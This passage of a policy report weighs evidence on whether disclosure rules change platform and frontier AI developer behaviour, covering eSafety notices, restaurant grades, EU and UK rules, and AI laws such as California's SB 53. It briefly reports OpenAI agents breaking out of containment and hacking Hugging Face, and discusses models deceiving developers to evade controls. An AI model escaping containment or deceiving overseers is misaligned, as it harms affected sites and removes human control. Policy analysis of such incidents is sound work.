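Two uncooperative companies are too few to establish a general rule, but compulsion matters most for them. Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok reported under the voluntary codes year after year. The main weakness in their case was that they could drop a subject when it became inconvenient, as they did with fact-checking, whereas a company cannot remove questions from a compulsory notice.

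Mandatory reporting has done much less to improve the quality of the answers, and a precise question in a voluntary code can produce more useful information than a vague one in a statute. YouTube's report under Singapore's binding code lacked basic figures, and Facebook's mandatory report in Germany was more misleading than most of the voluntary ones. The detailed template in Europe's voluntary code produced information that no mandatory report contained. According to Democracy Reporting International, the code was the only source of figures on how many researchers had applied to platforms for data and how many had been turned down.

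Outside checks made the biggest difference in quality. Moonshot, a firm ACMA hired to advise on measuring how well platforms dealt with misinformation, concluded that independent verification of the companies' data was "essentially infeasible". IMDA avoided that difficulty by testing smaller things. An official can report 100 posts and count how many disappear, which is easier than verifying how much misinformation YouTube removed in a year.

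Companies' compliance with the disinformation codes is a poor guide to how they would treat other subjects. People disagree about what counts as disinformation, most of it is legal, and by 2025 removing it had become politically risky in the United States. No large platform would publicly withdraw from a commitment to remove child abuse material. AI developers would therefore probably abandon a voluntary standard on, say, biological weapons more slowly than the 31% cut in Europe suggests.

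The scores cannot be compared with one another, because Europe's 1.9 out of 3 measures whether companies filled in a template properly, while Singapore's percentages measure what happened to harmful posts. Singapore's improvement also cannot be credited to reporting alone, because companies had a legal duty to deal with user reports and a regulator tested whether they did. California's law would have been a better test of compulsory reporting by itself, but the court blocked its central provisions within a year of the first reports being due.

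## Whether disclosure changed the design of algorithms

A company that answers a notice fully is still free to leave its product unchanged, so eSafety relies on publicity to make it do more. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013), in *Targeting Transparency*, call this process an "action cycle". A government makes companies publish facts in a standard form. Customers, or other people whose choices matter to a company, see, understand and act on those facts. The company notices their response and improves to win them back.

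The cycle can fail at any point. Customers may never see the information, or may have nowhere else to go. A company may not work out why customers left, or may improve the published number and little else. Weil and colleagues note that a hospital that has to report only some aspects of patient safety may neglect the others, or discourage the riskiest patients from coming.

Disclosure rules can also change what companies do before anybody reads the disclosures. According to Fung, Graham and Weil's *Full Disclosure* (2007), American pollution rules made companies measure and add up the toxic chemicals their plants released, often for the first time. Some chemical companies cut their pollution before the press or the public reacted. But some sudden drops in reported pollution came from new ways of estimating it and did not necessarily reflect a real fall.

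### Restaurant grades and workplace press releases

The best-known success of this kind is the hygiene grade card that Los Angeles County restaurants display in their windows. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and two months later the county started giving each restaurant it inspected a card with its grade. Inspectors had scored restaurants for years, but customers had not seen the results.

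Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied restaurant inspection scores and revenue from 1996 to 1998. Before grade cards were introduced, a better score brought a restaurant no extra revenue, but afterwards an A brought in 5% more than a B on average. They estimated that the cards raised inspection scores by about 5%, although the average score rose from about 75% to 90% over the period. A simple before-and-after comparison would therefore have exaggerated the effect several times over.

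Jin and Leslie also found that the cards cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20%. This finding has not held up well. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, collected 26 years of hospital data, compared with five in the original study. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California a few years before the cards, so admissions were already falling. When they applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply under the same title, defended their result but found no significant decline when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California.

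The dispute affects the health claim and also makes it less certain that the kitchens got cleaner, because Jin and Leslie had used the hospital figures to rule out the possibility that inspectors had simply become more generous. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue figures, so there is still good evidence that customers responded to the cards.

Even the part that worked had advantages that eSafety's reports lack. Diners saw the card while choosing where to eat, and could easily go next door. Inspectors graded every restaurant on the same scale. This took about 75,000 inspections in 2003, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure. eSafety's October 2023 report is more than 150 pages long and relies on the companies' own answers. A parent who reads it and dislikes how TikTok ranks videos can delete the app, but can't move their child's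 friends to a better one.

Publicity can also work through people other than customers. In 2009 the US workplace safety regulator, OSHA, started issuing press releases about sites that had broken safety rules. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) found that one press release improved compliance at other sites as much as 210 extra inspections would have. Other companies within about three miles of the named site committed 73% fewer violations, according to the American Economic Association. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers worried about how their workers would react.

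This is the best evidence for eSafety's approach, but OSHA was publicising breaches of binding law that its own inspectors had found. Another employer reading the press release knew that OSHA could inspect them too, whereas companies that fall short of the Expectations face no such inspection.

### Sequence, attribution and comparison

The evidence for disclosure varies in strength. The weakest evidence is that a company disclosed something and later changed it. Stronger evidence is a company's statement that it made the change because of the disclosure, or internal records that show this. Internal records are better than statements, since a company may credit the regulator to flatter it or claim the credit itself. The strongest evidence comes from comparison with similar companies that did not have to disclose. Johnson could make this comparison because OSHA used a cutoff to decide which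 cases to publicise, and cases just above the cutoff were much like those just below it.

Twitter's case shows why a change that follows a regulator's notice is weak evidence that the notice caused it. After Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, the share of child abuse material that it detected before anyone reported it fell from 90% to 75% within three months. Twitter later told eSafety that the share had improved. eSafety could claim the recovery as a success because it had sent its notice in February 2023, but the new owner had caused the fall without a regulator's involvement, and the company may simply have been repairing the damage.

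### Better detection tools

eSafety is confident that its notices work. Its briefing notes for parliament in April 2026 state that its transparency processes "shine a light on industry practice and drive change", and eSafety offered the progress in its latest report as evidence.

eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2*, which covers the first half of 2025, credits every company with some improvement. Microsoft had been checking Outlook attachments for known abuse images only in emails sent from North America, and extended the checks to emails sent worldwide. Google joined Take It Down, a service that helps platforms find and remove sexual images of people under 18. Snap's moderators cut their median time for handling user reports of possible abuse material from 90 minutes to 11. In the next round, Meta reported that it had started using large language models to look for grooming in Instagram's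 private messages.

Several changes also closed gaps that eSafety had been complaining about for years:

| Change | When eSafety raised the problem | When the company acted |
|---|---|---|
| Skype detected live child abuse in some video calls | 2022 | February 2025 |
| Discord matched videos against known abuse videos, in a limited way | October 2023 | First half of 2025 |
| Microsoft checked files stored in OneDrive, as well as shared ones | December 2022 | After June 2025 |
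| Discord blocked links to known abuse material | October 2023 | Second half of 2025 |
| Google matched known abuse videos in Gmail and Chat | October 2023 | Second half of 2025 |

These tools find abuse material or keep people away from it. None of them changes how an algorithm ranks posts.

The dates also weaken eSafety's claim. It published the first set of periodic answers in August 2025, after the second reporting period had ended, so publicity from that report cannot have caused anything companies did in the first half of 2025. Having to answer the questions might have prompted them to act, as with the chemical companies that acted before anyone had read their figures. The reports from 2022 and 2023 might also have had a delayed effect.

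But a legal duty explains the timing better. Australia's binding standards require providers of messaging, email and file storage to disrupt and deter the sharing of child abuse material effectively. They took effect on 22 December 2024, a week after the first reporting period ended, and every change in the table came after that date. Discord and Google left their gaps open for 14 months after eSafety published them, and closed them only once the standards applied.

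eSafety also does more than publish. The Commissioner said in July 2026 that her office had given several platforms evidence of how criminals were using them, with "clear guidance on how to stem the abuse", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse*. A company might act on free expert advice even if nobody ever published its answers.

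Sexual extortion of adults provides a partial test, because companies received notices about it but the binding rules on child abuse material do not cover it. Google joined StopNCII, a service that helps platforms recognise intimate images shared without consent, in the second half of 2025. However, a US law passed that May had already given platforms a year to set up a way of removing such images. Extortionists often reuse scripts, which software can learn to spot, but Apple did not use such software on iMessage, nor did Microsoft on Teams. Discord tried it in 2024 and dropped it after deciding that it was not accurate enough. By the end of 2025, Discord had given eSafety no specific plan to bring it back.

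Companies were almost as slow where the binding rules applied, so the delay is weaker evidence against disclosure by itself than it first appears. At the end of 2025, eSafety found that Microsoft was still the only company with a tool for detecting live child abuse in video calls, and that several services did not look for new abuse images (those not yet in a database). Both tasks are harder than matching known images, especially on encrypted services, so technical difficulty probably explains part of the delay.

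eSafety's data does not allow a proper comparison between companies that received a notice and those that did not. It collects regular answers only from the companies it questions, so nobody knows whether similar companies made the same improvements without a notice. It also chose several of the companies because they had done badly before, and companies with the most room to improve may improve anyway.

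eSafety has itself been less positive at times. In August 2025 eSafety complained of "minimal progress" by some of the world's richest companies, despite its reports in 2022 and 2023. The notices probably did help, since they named particular missing tools and companies later introduced several of them. But the evidence for this is only sequence, and it suggests that the older reports achieved little until binding rules arrived.

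### What companies said about their ranking

eSafety has asked about recommender systems in at least two rounds of notices. The first was in February 2023, more than a year before the Expectations mentioned these systems by name. eSafety used the general expectations about safety to ask five companies what their systems were designed to do and which signals mattered most.

| Service | Stated aim | Main signals |
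|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Help people find videos they want to watch and will value | Clicks, watch time, surveys, shares, likes and dislikes |
| Twitter | Increase time on the platform, and show posts likely to attract engagement and unlikely to be reported | Likes, retweets, replies, views, past contact with the author, how recent the post is |
| TikTok | Show personalised and varied videos while keeping users safe | Viewing time, likes, shares, accounts followed, details of the video and device |
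| Twitch | Connect viewers with streamers and communities | What the user and similar users have watched |
| Discord | None given; it said it sorted its list of public servers by size, without a recommender system | For its Server Home feature, the age of the server and message, and the number of reactions |

Some of the disclosures are useful. Twitter admitted that it wanted people to spend more time on the platform, and TikTok said that finishing a long video counts for much more in its recommendations than living in the same country as the video's creator. But the comparison covers only the companies' aims and the data they used, with no figures for how often their systems recommended harmful material. YouTube also said that its system has no set formula and that its responsibility to society can override the signals, which outsiders cannot check.

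Outside researchers had come closer to showing what the systems actually did. eSafety's report cites the Stanford Internet Observatory, which found that a user who followed one account selling sexual images of children would receive suggestions for other such accounts. A regulator could act on that finding far more easily than on a statement that a system aims to connect viewers with communities.

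Twitter, one of the five companies, published much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, two days after its reply to eSafety was due. The notice almost certainly did not influence the decision, because Musk had been calling for publication since 2022.

eSafety returned to the subject in the periodic notices of July 2024, two months after the new provision on recommender systems. It asked Google, Meta and Snap whether they tested these systems for amplifying harmful material, and they said yes. Its summaries of the second and third rounds list dozens of tools and improvements, but no change to a recommender system. So there is no documented case in these reports of a company redesigning its ranking after the 2024 provision, let alone because of it. A company may have done so without announcing it. The February 2023 notices also covered only one past period, so the answers cannot show whether,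 for example, X still ranks posts to increase time on the platform.

The contrast with detection tools makes commercial sense. Matching files against a list of known abuse images takes engineering work, but it costs a company almost no revenue, and no respectable advertiser or user will object. A ranking change that makes a feed less absorbing reduces the time people spend looking at adverts. Ranking changes are also much harder to see. If a journalist reports that Discord does not block certain links, everyone will know that Discord has to block them, but if a company reports that watch time is one of its ranking signals, it is not obvious what it should use instead.

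Publicity can change an algorithmic feature that is simple and visible. Snapchat's "Solar System" feature showed paying subscribers how close they were to each friend, so a child could discover that a best friend ranked them seventh. In April 2024, after critical press coverage, Snap switched the feature off by default. The main feed is much harder to change this way, because users cannot see its scores and the business depends on it.

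eSafety seems to have recognised early that questions would not be enough. In the same month as its first notices on ranking, it was also negotiating Australia's binding industry codes. iTnews' *eSafety grills Twitter, Google, TikTok, Discord and Twitch* (2023) reported that the Commissioner had asked the industry association for stronger commitments "to improve ranking algorithms" after reviews or tests.

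### What binding rules changed

Under the United Kingdom's Age Appropriate Design Code, a statutory code that took effect in 2021, online services that children are likely to use should apply strict privacy settings by default. Wood (2024), in *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives*, counted 128 child safety and privacy changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced since 2017. The companies announced 42 of them in 2021, compared with an average of about 12 in each of the other years. Almost half of the 128 were changes to default settings, such as making children's accounts private. Wood also lists changes to recommender systems among the most important.

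This evidence shows only the order of events, but it is stronger than anything in the Australian record because the spike is so large and so many of the changes match what the code requires. The changes may also have had other causes. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, leaked the company's internal research on how Instagram affected teenagers, which caused a scandal in several countries. Her leak was also a form of disclosure, but a different kind from the reports that companies write for regulators.

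A minor setting and a major redesign each count as one change, and the count includes only changes that companies chose to announce. Wood wrote to 50 companies to ask what they had changed, and eight replied, all with limited information. eSafety would have learned much more with compulsory notices, which shows that disclosure powers can at least help to evaluate other rules.

Wood's 2026 follow-up was less encouraging. According to Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, the same four companies were now mainly adding tools for users, especially parental controls. Unlike accounts that are private by default, parental controls protect only children whose parents find them and switch them on. Wood said such tools shift responsibility for safety to the child (LSE, *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change*). Other platforms in the study were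 still mostly changing their defaults.

The follow-up also found that 46 of 70 platforms had at least one way of checking ages, and many gave the UK's Online Safety Act as their reason. So the law clearly changed their products, but it is less clear how much it protected children. Posos Devrani cites an early survey in which almost half of children thought the checks were easy to get round, about a third said they had done so, and more than a quarter of parents had let them. A later survey by Internet Matters (2026), a British online safety charity, found that children had noticed some positive changes since the Act's children's codes took effect, but the survey had no comparison group of children elsewhere.

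The European Union has gone further by regulating ranking directly. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a version of their recommender systems that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like. Meta and TikTok announced these options in August 2023, just before the duty took effect, and said they were complying with the law. They made the change for users in Europe, although they run much the same apps elsewhere. This is close to a comparison of the same apps with and without the duty, and it suggests that the law caused the change, because companies that had changed their minds about algorithms in general would have made it elsewhere too.

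Nine months after Europe required platforms to offer an alternative to the personalised feed, Australia added a non-binding version, qualified by "where technically feasible". The companies had built the feature for Europe by then, so feasibility can't have been much of an obstacle. The Australian government still decided in 2026 that it needed a law. Even the European rule only guarantees that people have an alternative, so if most of them stay with the personalised feed, the algorithm still determines what they see.

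The Act also requires these platforms to assess the risks of their design, reduce them and publish reports on their findings. In April 2024, TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain without first assessing its risks. The app let users earn vouchers by collecting points for watching videos. The European Commission opened a case on 22 April and threatened to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them two days later. In August, it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

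Disclosure played a part here, since the missing risk assessment gave the Commission grounds to act. But the Commission could also order TikTok to stop offering the rewards and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue. eSafety has no equivalent power under the Expectations when a company reports that it has not assessed a risk. The rewards were also easy to give up because they were a new and separate feature.

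The case against TikTok's main app has moved more slowly. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that the app's addictive design broke the Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. By then TikTok had been under a duty to reduce such risks for about two and a half years. The Commission has been investigating Facebook and Instagram on similar grounds since May 2024. Binding law can therefore also be slow to change a recommender system, particularly when the company disagrees that its design is harmful.

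### Keeping children away from the algorithm

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s took effect on 10 December 2025. One aim was to protect children from recommender systems and other features that encourage them to spend more time on a platform. The ban is meant to remove children from the platforms, but it does not require companies to change those features.

By March 2026 the platforms had stopped more than 300,000 accounts on top of the 4.7 million they had reported in December. According to early estimates, the share of under-16s with accounts fell from 49.7% to 31.3% within months, a relative drop of 37%. This drop is easy to attribute to the law, because the platforms removed the accounts to comply with it and few children would have given theirs up otherwise.

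The share of children with an account was still almost two thirds of its original level. The figures do not measure how much less time children spent with recommender systems. A child can watch videos on some platforms without an account, use a parent's, or open a new one with a false birth date. Children who know the rules have changed may also be less willing to admit they have an account.

eSafety also reported several product changes that followed its talks with the platforms in the first few months. Snap, Meta and TikTok made it easier to report under-age users, and Google introduced an extra age check for some people who tried to change their date of birth. eSafety confirmed some of the improvements by testing the platforms itself. It was investigating five platforms at the time, and could ask a court for penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Discord, by comparison, took about two years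 to block links after eSafety first published that it did not.

### What nobody measured

Counts of announcements and accounts are only indirect evidence about recommender systems. A direct test would record what the systems recommended before and after a rule took effect. Researchers could set up identical accounts in Australia and New Zealand, pause on the same violent clips in each, and log what the platform recommended next. If the Australian accounts received less violent content after the 2024 provision and the New Zealand accounts did not, that would be good evidence that the provision had worked. The comparison would miss any change that a platform made in both countries.

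No published study appears to have done this for the Australian provision, and Wood's count for the UK does not measure what children's feeds contained. Jin and Leslie had a baseline for their restaurant research because Los Angeles inspectors had scored kitchens for years before the cards were introduced. eSafety had no equivalent for feeds when the provision took effect in May 2024, and researchers cannot now create test accounts to see what feeds contained before then. The platforms may still have records of what they recommended, and if so, eSafety could request figures from those records in a notice.

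## Disclosure rules that frontier AI developers already face

Since 2023, governments have been asking frontier AI developers to describe their safety work. The record of how developers have responded is short, and much of it comes from outsiders reading what developers chose to publish. But it covers the companies that would receive a notice, so it is a better guide to their behaviour than anything Facebook or TikTok has done.

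### Promises to the White House in 2023

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. The commitments included red-teaming models, sharing information about risks, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what the models could do. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether they did.

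The study split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored each company using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two people independently scored every company. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team discussed the rest. On average, the companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%.

A zero on an indicator means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. The companies had promised to publish such evidence for only one of the eight commitments. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, and the average for that commitment was 17%. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure.) Some of the 11 may have had excellent security and good reasons not to disclose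 it. However, at least one company met each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably have disclosed more without making their weights easier to steal.

Some of the high scores are no more informative. The average score for labelling AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because half of the companies made no such models and most of those got full marks automatically. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

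The first seven companies to sign averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, the high scores are weak evidence of what the commitments achieved. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, partly to show whether they have done anything they would not have done anyway.

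### The Seoul deadline

The commitments that companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 were easier to check because they had a deadline. Each company promised that before the Paris summit in February 2025 it would publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do about them. Signatories also had to say what level of risk they would consider intolerable. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) records that they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level.

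Four companies had published safety frameworks by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) puts the number at 12 by May 2025. Six months later, it was still 12 of the 20 signatories. The eight without one included MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies named in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

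So at least 40% of the signatories missed the deadline, and those that were late in May 2025 seem to have remained late. Compliance was much worse than with eSafety's compulsory notices, where the regulator took formal action over about one in eight. The deadline probably sped up some of the other signatories, since the number of frameworks tripled in the eight months around it.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. The scores were low, which they accept may be natural in such a young field. They also found the commitments so vague that outsiders could not predict what a company would do, or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word. If a framework promises "appropriate safeguards" before a dangerous model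 is released, almost any release will comply. Australia's expectation of "reasonable steps" is just as vague, but eSafety can follow up with precise questions.

Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, have promised to have outside reviewers check whether they follow their own safety frameworks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* describes one version of such a review in which the findings stay inside the company. That might improve the company's conduct, but the public would still have to rely on the company's own account of its compliance.

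### The Hiroshima reports

The voluntary scheme that most resembles eSafety's notices is part of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries started in 2023. Since February 2025, organisations have been able to answer a common set of questions about how they manage AI risks, and the OECD publishes their answers.

In the first round, 24 organisations submitted answers. Reviewers found these high-level, inconsistent in scope, and difficult to compare or verify, according to *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies respond to AI risks. Researchers had made much the same complaints about Europe's disinformation code.

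A second version of the questions appeared in May 2026. *Unmitigated?* calls it an improvement, but the questions still don't cover which risks an organisation faces or which safeguard addresses each risk, so a developer could complete the report without naming any danger from its models. eSafety got its most useful answers by asking whether a specific product had a specific tool. An equivalent question for a developer would be whether it tested its latest model's ability to help with biological weapons before release, and what it changed afterwards.

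### The White House accord of 2026

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which were among the first to sign the White House's voluntary AI commitments in 2023, are not on the list. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

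The accord set no deadlines for its four commitments. The companies agreed to deadlines on 3 December, with SpaceX now listed in place of its subsidiary xAI. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The controls are meant, among other things, to keep models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

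The accord is better drafted than the 2023 version, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the pledges are still voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company could hire an auditor on time and learn nothing from the audit for a year. None of the accord's deadlines had passed by early December, so it has no compliance record yet.

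### What developers leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides the longest series of figures on what AI developers disclose. A foundation model is one that people can adapt to many uses. In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a company built its main model, what the model is like, and how people use it.

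The researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. They compiled reports for another six from public information, with some help from an AI agent, and left out the remaining ten. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple were among those that declined, and one company replied that its team was too busy.

The average score was 41 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

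The fall in the average score from 58 to 41 overstates how much more secretive companies became. Only nine indicators stayed the same from 2024 to 2025, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. They also added four companies (xAI, Midjourney, Alibaba and DeepSeek) that averaged about 22. Without those four, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

But part of the decline is real. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. The share of companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). A regulator that could issue compulsory notices would not have that problem, or could at least fine the companies that refused.

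| Company | White House indicators met by end of 2024 (Wang and colleagues) | Change in transparency score, 2024 to 2025 (Wan and colleagues) | Wrote its own index report in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Down 14 points | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Down 5 | No |
| Google | 77% | Down 6 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | Not scored in 2025 | Declined |
| Amazon | 67% | Down 2 | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | Down 29 | Yes |
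| IBM | 53% | Up, to 95 | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | Not scored in 2025 | Declined |
| Apple | 13% | Not scored in 2025 | Declined |

Companies disclosed least about the data and computing power they used for training, how people used their models, and what effects the models had. Six of them, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon, earned no points for disclosing basic facts about their models, such as size and structure.

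The companies were more open about safety tests, but most gave outsiders too little information to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, and a model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues think that large developers want to avoid a very low score but have little reason to seek a high one. A regulator that relies on publicity may therefore only embarrass companies into matching their competitors. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses. They may have scored higher because business customers ask harder questions than people who use a chatbot at home, and can switch to another supplier.

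### California's law

By 2025 California's legislature had decided that voluntary reporting was not enough. In its formal findings, which *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026) reproduces in a collection of legal rules, the legislature acknowledged that major developers already published safety frameworks. But it added that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The resulting law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), took effect in January 2026.

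SB 53 is the AI law most like the Australian model. It requires developers to disclose their safety practices but mostly lets them decide what those practices should be. A developer with annual revenue above US$500 million must write and publish a safety framework, review it every year and update it within 30 days of a material change. The framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights and the developer's internal use of its models, according to the National Law Review. Developers also publish a report on each new frontier model, including its intended uses and any restrictions on them.

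The main difference from Australia is that a developer can be penalised for breaking its own framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the law basically requires a company to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

Some information goes only to the state. Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to another page of the National Law Review, large developers must also send the office a summary every three months of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries cover a gap in the Australian approach, since the Expectations hardly apply to a model that a developer keeps in-house.

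The office will give the public only anonymised annual summaries of incidents, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). The law firm ZwillGen notes that the first is due after 1 January 2027. There are so few frontier developers, though, that readers may be able to guess which company an incident involved.

The legislature removed some of the bill's means of checking what developers disclose. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from US$100 million to US$500 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments also narrowed the protection for whistleblowers. The new protections apply to employees whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, so an engineer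 on another team who discovers a problem may not qualify. California has since passed laws that set standards for independent audits of AI, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. These laws may make up for some of the changes.

### Two early tests of SB 53

The Midas Project made the first public accusation in February 2026, within weeks of the law taking effect. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments, and therefore the law, when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance" (Nolan 2026). The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but no penalty appears to have followed.

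SB 53 deserves some credit for making developers' frameworks public, since outside groups couldn't otherwise compare releases with them. But the law also gives developers a reason to write vaguely. A company can be caught breaking a promise not to release any model that scores above 50% on a particular test, but not a promise to "carefully consider" the result. LinkedIn and others cut their commitments under Europe's disinformation code just before audits began, and an AI developer can get much the same protection by making its commitments vaguer.

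The second test was a real incident in which OpenAI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

SB 53 sets a high threshold for reporting safety incidents. According to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a legal blog, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside testing and significantly increases the risk of a catastrophe. Developers can therefore leave an escape that hurts nobody unreported, although a regulator would want that early warning. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Gavin Newsom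 should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, nevertheless announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Like a transparency notice, a subpoena makes a company answer specific questions, but an official normally sends one because something has already gone wrong.

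Bonta's office was still building its expertise. In an interview in The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, he said he was creating an AI accountability programme while also investigating xAI over sexualised images made with Grok. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The report supports the law's approach, which is to trust developers to design their own safety practices and give public bodies the power to verify what they say, but so far California has relied more on trust than on verification.

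SB 53 is also more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than the law at issue in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, because the disclosures it requires are mainly about tests, safeguards and incidents.

### New York and the European Union

SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois. All three cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). New York's RAISE Act sets maximum fines of US$1 million for a first violation and US$3 million for later ones. It takes effect in 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet.

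The European Union's AI Act goes further, since it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to reduce severe risks as well as report on them. An optional code of practice describes one way to comply. A company that signs it sends the European Commission its safety framework and a report on each model, and publishes summaries where necessary. Meta refused to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both still have to obey the Act.

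All developers of general-purpose models must also publish a summary of the content they used for training. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) points out that a developer may rationally prefer to break such a rule, because an honest answer could expose it to a copyright or privacy case. Anthropic agreed to pay US$1.5 billion to settle one copyright lawsuit. The paper puts the penalty under California's separate training data law at up to US$2,500 per violation, so staying silent could easily be cheaper there.

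Companies that fail to disclose face larger fines in Europe, where the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with Alphabet's 2024 revenue, 3% would be about US$10.5 billion. Under SB 53, the same company could be fined at most US$1 million per violation, which is not much more than eSafety can get for an unanswered notice.

| Law | What developers must publish | What goes only to the regulator | Maximum fine | Record by early December 2026 |
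|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | Incident reports; quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | US$1 million per violation | One public allegation, against OpenAI; one major incident below the reporting threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety framework | Incident reports, within 72 hours | US$1 million, then US$3 million | Not yet in force |
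| EU AI Act | Summary of training content | Technical documents on request; incident reports; under the code, full frameworks and model reports | €15 million or 3% of turnover | No completed case |

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026, and four months is too short to finish a case. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the code scored slightly higher for transparency than those that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the code improves transparency, because they scored the companies before enforcement began and more open companies may have been more willing to sign.

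### Whether any developer changed its models

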